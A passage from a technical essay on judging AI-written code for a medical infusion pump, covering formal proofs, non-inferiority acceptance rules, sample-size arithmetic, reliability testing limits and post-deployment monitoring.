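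Specifications can be wrong too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined C code that Amazon's cloud computing division had already verified and found several significant mistakes in the specifications. One report led Amazon to audit related libraries, where it found many similar problems. Another mistake had been hidden by a faulty stub, which is a simplified version of a function used to make a proof easier. In the pump, a stub might assume that the flow sensor always returns a reading, so the proof would not cover sensor failures.

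Proof reduces how much people have to trust. *Granite* (2026) verifies a processor and lists what a reader must still take on trust: a specification of about 700 lines, models of the memory and the outside world, the proof checker, and the tool that writes out the finished design. The list doesn't include the processor design itself. A person could read the specification in about six hours at Fagan's rate of 125 lines an hour for preparing to inspect code, though mathematical text may take longer.

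### What a proof makes unnecessary

A proof that the dose module meets its specification rules out coding errors that would violate that specification, whoever wrote the code, as long as the proof's assumptions hold and the unproved parts work. Reviewers then don't have to look for such errors, and the company doesn't need to compare how often people and AI make them or measure how many reviewers catch.

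Even with a formal proof, the company still needs to compare how often people and AI write a wrong specification, and how many of those mistakes its reviewers find. In the earlier example of a series of checks, the delivered code had 1.8 coding errors and 2.5 misread requirements per thousand lines. A complete proof would remove the 1.8 coding errors. But if the people or the AI writing the specification had misread the requirements in the same way, all 2.5 of the other defects would remain.

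A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. If the dose formula has a proof but the alarm code doesn't, the company still has to compare defect rates for the alarm code. Two dose programs proved against the same specification can't share a coding error that violates it, but if the specification is wrong, both can still give the same wrong dose.

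## Setting an acceptance rule and the evidence it needs

Where no proof covers the AI-written code, the pump company has to judge it from the defects in a sample. The company should write down its acceptance rule before collecting the sample, because a company that has already seen the results can usually find a rule that those results satisfy.

The rule applies to a way of producing code, which consists of a specific model, its prompts and tools, and the checks that follow. The dose module alone is too small to judge the AI by, so most of the evidence has to come from other code the AI wrote in the same way.

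### The procedure in order

1. Fix the baseline, the unit and the severity scale. The baseline here is the company's own programmers, after its usual reviews and tests. The unit is defects per task, so that shorter code for the same job brings neither a penalty nor a bonus. A severe defect is one that could give a wrong dose or silence an alarm.
2. Fix the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the baseline the AI may be and still pass. Drug regulators use such margins to compare a new drug with an established one. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is a draft, the margin should reflect the loss that patients can accept. It is bad practice to pick one because a trial of feasible size can reach it.
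3. Draw tasks at random from the work the AI will do. Give the same written requirements to the AI and to programmers who work without AI.
4. Search both sets of code equally hard, with the same tests, tools, reviewers and hours. Put all the code in one format and remove anything that identifies the author. Someone who doesn't know the author should decide whether each finding is a defect and how severe it is.
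5. Estimate the share of defects that the search misses, separately for human and AI code, by seeding known errors. Adjust the counts accordingly.
6. Calculate how much worse than the baseline the AI could plausibly be, and accept its code only if that figure is below the margin.
7. Apply separate limits to severe defects and to errors that AI-written programs share. Code that breaks either limit fails, however good its overall rate.

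### When the search finds no defects

The simplest rule sets a fixed limit, such as 0.1 defects per KLOC, and needs no comparison with human code. If the AI's code has r defects per KLOC and they occur independently, the chance that n KLOC contain none is e<sup>−rn</sup>. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a company that finds no defects in n KLOC can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

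Showing that the defect rate is below 0.1 per KLOC takes a clean search of 3/0.1 = 30 KLOC if the search would find every defect, or 3/(0.1 × 0.6) = 50 KLOC if it would find 60% of them. With a search that finds 60%, a clean result for the dose module alone shows only that the rate is below 1 per KLOC.

A rule that allows no defects also rejects a lot of good code. Suppose the AI's true rate is 0.05 defects per KLOC, half the limit. A search of 50 KLOC that finds 60% of the defects would find 1.5 on average, and the AI would have only a 22% chance of passing with none found. The company could instead search 325 KLOC at the same detection rate and accept up to 12 defects found. An AI at 0.1 per KLOC would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but one at 0.05 would have about an 80% chance.

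### How much code a comparison with people takes

Comparing the AI with programmers takes far more code, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the margin is 25%, so the AI may have at most 1.25 times as many defects. The company wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting an AI that is exactly 25% worse, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is exactly as good as the programmers. The number of defects it needs to find in each group is approximately:

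D = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln 1.25)² ≈ 248

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. A medical trial in Uganda with the same settings, *Safety of discontinuing cotrimoxazole prophylaxis among HIV infected adults on anti-retroviral therapy*, provides a check on the formula. Its design required 494 events across two groups, or 247 in each.

At 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code, finding 250 defects in each group requires 2.5 million lines from the programmers and another 2.5 million from the AI, even if the search misses nothing. The amount of code needed depends heavily on the margin.

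| Most defects allowed, relative to people | Defects needed in each group | Lines in each group at 0.1 per KLOC | Lines in each group at 4 per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1,361 | 13.6 million | 340,000 |
| 1.25 times | 248 | 2.5 million | 62,000 |
| 1.5 times | 75 | 750,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 times | 26 | 260,000 | 6,500 |

The European Medicines Agency normally allows only a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting a drug, and using that limit here would raise the 248 to about 315. The requirement falls if the AI is better than the programmers. If its code had 20% fewer defects than theirs, the AI would have an 80% chance of passing once the search had found about 70 defects in the human code and 56 in the AI's.

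At the pump company's baseline of 0.3 defects per KLOC, the comparison needs about 830,000 lines from each author, which is far more code than a pump contains. The company could instead compare the code before review, when there might be 10 defects per KLOC and 25,000 lines from each would be enough. That would show how good the AI's drafts are, but the company would still have to measure how many defects each later check removes.

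Another option is to accept the AI's code provisionally. The US Food and Drug Administration did something similar with diabetes drugs in 2008, as *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes. Before approval, a company had to show that its drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths to less than 1.8 times the comparison group's. If the data could not rule out an increase of 1.3 times or more, the company also had to run a trial after approval. With equal groups and an 80% chance of passing a harmless drug, the 1.8 limit takes about 45 events in each group and the 1.3 limit about 230. (*DPP-4 inhibitors and GLP-1RAs* notes that the agency updated its guidance in 2020.)

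A pump maker could accept a wide margin for the display code and collect more data while hospitals use it. Doing the same for the dose code would mean testing on patients whether the AI is worse, which is hard to justify unless a separate safeguard would stop a wrong dose.

### From counts to a verdict

Suppose the search finds 260 defects in the programmers' code and 270 in the AI's code for the same tasks. The ratio is 1.04, and its 95% upper limit is:

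1.04 × e<sup>1.645 × √(1/260 + 1/270)</sup> ≈ 1.20

This is below 1.25, so the AI passes. If the search had found 290 defects in the AI's code, the ratio would be 1.12 and the upper limit 1.28. The AI would fail, even though its code had only 12% more defects in the sample, because the data would not rule out a difference of more than 25%.

The calculation assumes that the search finds the same share of defects in human and AI code. If seeding shows that it finds 60% of those in the human code and 48% of those in the AI code, the counts of 260 and 270 become estimated totals of 433 and 563. The AI code then has 30% more defects than the human code and fails the acceptance rule.

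Seeding also adds uncertainty. If reviewers find 60 of 100 seeded errors for each author, the measured yields are equal, but the true yields could easily differ by enough to matter. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the upper limit from 1.20 to about 1.32, so the AI fails on the same counts that passed before. If reviewers find 600 of 1,000 for each author, the upper limit is about 1.21 and the AI passes. The company therefore has to plan for enough seeded errors as well as enough code.

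### Limits for severe and shared errors

A comparison large enough to judge the overall defect rate is usually too small to judge the rate of severe defects. In the C-130J study, about 6% of the faults were safety-critical. If that share held here, 250 defects would include about 14 severe ones. Even if people and the AI had 14 each, the upper confidence limit on the ratio of the AI's severe-defect rate to the human rate would be 1.9, so the company couldn't rule out that the AI's rate was nearly twice as high.

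A fixed limit is more practical. The company could allow no known severe defects in released code and require a search that finds none in enough code to support a stated defect rate. If it does find a severe defect, it should follow the Shuttle team's example and look for the same mistake in everything else the model has written. The model may have repeated the mistake in code that nobody has searched as closely, so it isn't enough to correct the one defect and continue the count.

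For a main program and its backup, the limit should apply to how often both fail on the same input. If both run on a million inputs that represent real use and never fail together, the rule of three puts their joint failure rate below 3 per million. In the missile experiment, pairs of human-written programs failed together 13 times per million inputs.

Testing cannot practically confirm much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) gives an example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the company might conclude that the pair was a thousand times safer than it is.

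### Why testing can't show the lowest failure rates

The rule of three also applies to failures in operation. If a program runs for t hours without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3/t per hour. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the target for the most critical aircraft functions, takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

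Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by estimating a program's reliability from its record of running without failure. If an observer starts with no opinion about the program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

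Fixing defects during testing doesn't save enough time. Engineers can fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate it, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli did this for one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one correction to 0.08% after six. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 corrections to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in testing lengthened the average time to failure less than fourfold.

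The fixes can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the program is run for a long time afterwards.

Some functions are an exception because computers can test them much faster than anyone uses them. Suppose the pump calculates a dose once an hour, and the answer depends only on the numbers entered. One wrong dose in a billion hours is then one in a billion calculations. At 10,000 tests a second, three billion tests would take three and a half days. But the test inputs must match what nurses enter, and the company needs a way to know the right answer each time. Littlewood and Strigini note in a 2011 follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment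 and the source of correct answers now matter more. The pump's motor control can't be tested this quickly, because it runs many times a second and depends on what happened earlier.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require measuring reliability, because it is practical only in some cases. A company that merely follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. The dose calculation is a good candidate for measurement even though the rest of the pump's software isn't.

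### Evidence used in place of testing

For the most critical functions, engineers rely on their development methods, proofs, simple designs and small changes to designs with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examine how much confidence each can add. If a development method has met its target on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Few companies could tell whether their earlier projects met a target of one failure in a billion hours.

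Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the factor of thousands or millions that such targets require. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without failure only if they believed something close to that before the test.

Good practice and proofs do support a different claim, that the program may have no defects at all. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that standards confuse this claim with the claim that the failure rate is low. A careful process can make it more likely that the dose module has no defects, but it doesn't show how often the module will fail if it does have them. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

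The company can also design the pump so that less depends on the software. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from other equipment. If a separate circuit in the pump stops large overdoses, a software failure rate of one in 10,000 may be low enough for those cases. The company could show that rate by running 30,000 representative tests without a failure.

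### How an acceptance rule goes wrong

A company can make its AI look better than it is by comparing it with old records. Suppose its programmers delivered 0.5 defects per thousand lines of code five years ago and now deliver 0.3. An AI that delivers 0.55 is only 10% worse than the old figure but 83% worse than the programmers it would replace. Measuring the AI and the programmers over the same period avoids this problem. A company can also get a misleading pass by trying several models. If it tries five that are all just bad enough to fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. Naming the model in advance prevents this.

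The European Medicines Agency warns that insensitive measurement in a non-inferiority test makes two treatments look more alike, and so makes a wrong acceptance more likely. When a new drug is tested against nothing, careless measurement usually makes a benefit harder to show. Suppose the programmers' code has 100 real defects and the AI's code has 150, and a static-analysis tool finds them all but adds 400 false alarms to each count. The totals are then 500 and 550, and the upper confidence limit on their ratio is 1.22, so the AI passes despite having 50% more defects. Confirming each finding before counting it would have exposed the difference.

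**Tests in the training data.** Improta and colleagues have published 27,346 of their most defect-prone tasks for evaluating new models, but any later model may have been trained on them. If an AI produces no defects on the 40% of tasks it was trained on and 0.5 defects per KLOC on the rest, its measured rate will be 0.3, the same as the pump company's baseline. New tasks written by the company's engineers are safer, as long as the AI can't read the tests or reference answers while it works. The company should replace the tasks regularly.

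**Clustered defects.** The formulas treat every defect as a separate event, but an AI may repeat one mistake in many places. If its mistakes come in groups of five, a rate of 0.1 defects per KLOC means one group in every 50 KLOC. A 30 KLOC sample will then contain no defects 55% of the time, compared with 5% if defects were independent. Showing a rate below 0.1 would take 150 KLOC. Clustering also makes comparisons less certain. If both authors have 250 defects but the AI's come from 50 mistakes repeated five times each, the upper limit rises from 1.16 to 1.29 and the AI fails. The company should draw its sample from many unrelated tasks and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between tasks, not from the total defect count.

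### When the evidence expires

When the model is updated, the tests, proofs and hours of use for the dose module stay valid as long as the module and its use stay the same. But the measured defect rate no longer applies to the next module, because the new version may make different mistakes. A longer prompt, a new source of reference documents or permission to run tests can also change the AI's mistakes. The company should therefore record the exact model version, prompts and tools used for each module, and prevent automatic updates where the supplier allows it.

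After a minor change to a prompt, the company could rerun a smaller set of unseen tasks with a margin of 2, which takes about 26 defects in each group instead of the 250 needed for the full comparison. The smaller test would catch a large deterioration but not a 25% one, so passing it is a reason to keep using the existing evidence but does not replace the full comparison.

| Change or event | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
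|---|---|---|
| New model version | The AI's defect rate and the review yield on its code | The full comparison and the seeding |
| Minor change to prompts or tools | The AI's defect rate | A smaller comparison, then the full one if the result is poor |
| Change to an accepted module | Its tests, proofs and hours of use | All tests and proofs that the change could affect |
| New drugs, patients or sensors | Failure rates from earlier use | The hazard analysis, and tests with the new inputs |
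| New reviewers or a heavier workload | The review yield | The seeding |
| A severe defect that passed every check | The limit on severe defects | The search of all code from the same model |

The company also has to decide in advance how a repeated assessment will affect the original result. In Levy and Perl's scheme for certifying neural networks, a re-test against the same limit either confirms the original certificate or overturns it. If a pump maker kept the old result whenever the new one was worse, no re-test could overturn the original.

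### Monitoring after deployment

Once the pumps are in hospitals, the company needs to record how many hours they run, how many doses they calculate and what goes wrong. Each failure should be traceable to a version of the code and to the model that wrote it. If the separate circuit stops the motor because the software set the dose too high, that near miss counts as a software failure even though no patient is harmed.

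Complaints from hospitals are a poor measure of how often this happens, because a nurse who notices an odd dose may correct it and tell nobody. Drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Rather than rely on complaints, the company could have the pumps log every calculation and check a random sample each week with an independently written program.

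Monitoring needs a threshold for action, and frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose the company accepted the software on the basis that it would have at most one minor failure per million hours. A thousand pumps in constant use run for about 730,000 hours a month, so the company should expect up to 0.73 failures a month on average. If it investigates any month with three or more, software that just meets the limit will cause at least one false alarm in 37% of years. A threshold of four reduces that to 8%, but a real problem may take longer to detect. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, which deals with adverse events among plasma donors, sets the threshold for each look at the data so that the overall risk of a wrong conclusion stays at the chosen level.

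Severe failures need no threshold. A single wrong dose caused by the software should stop new releases of code written by the same AI model until engineers have found the mistake responsible and searched for it elsewhere. They should also decide whether pumps already in use can keep running, since every pump with that software version has the same defect.
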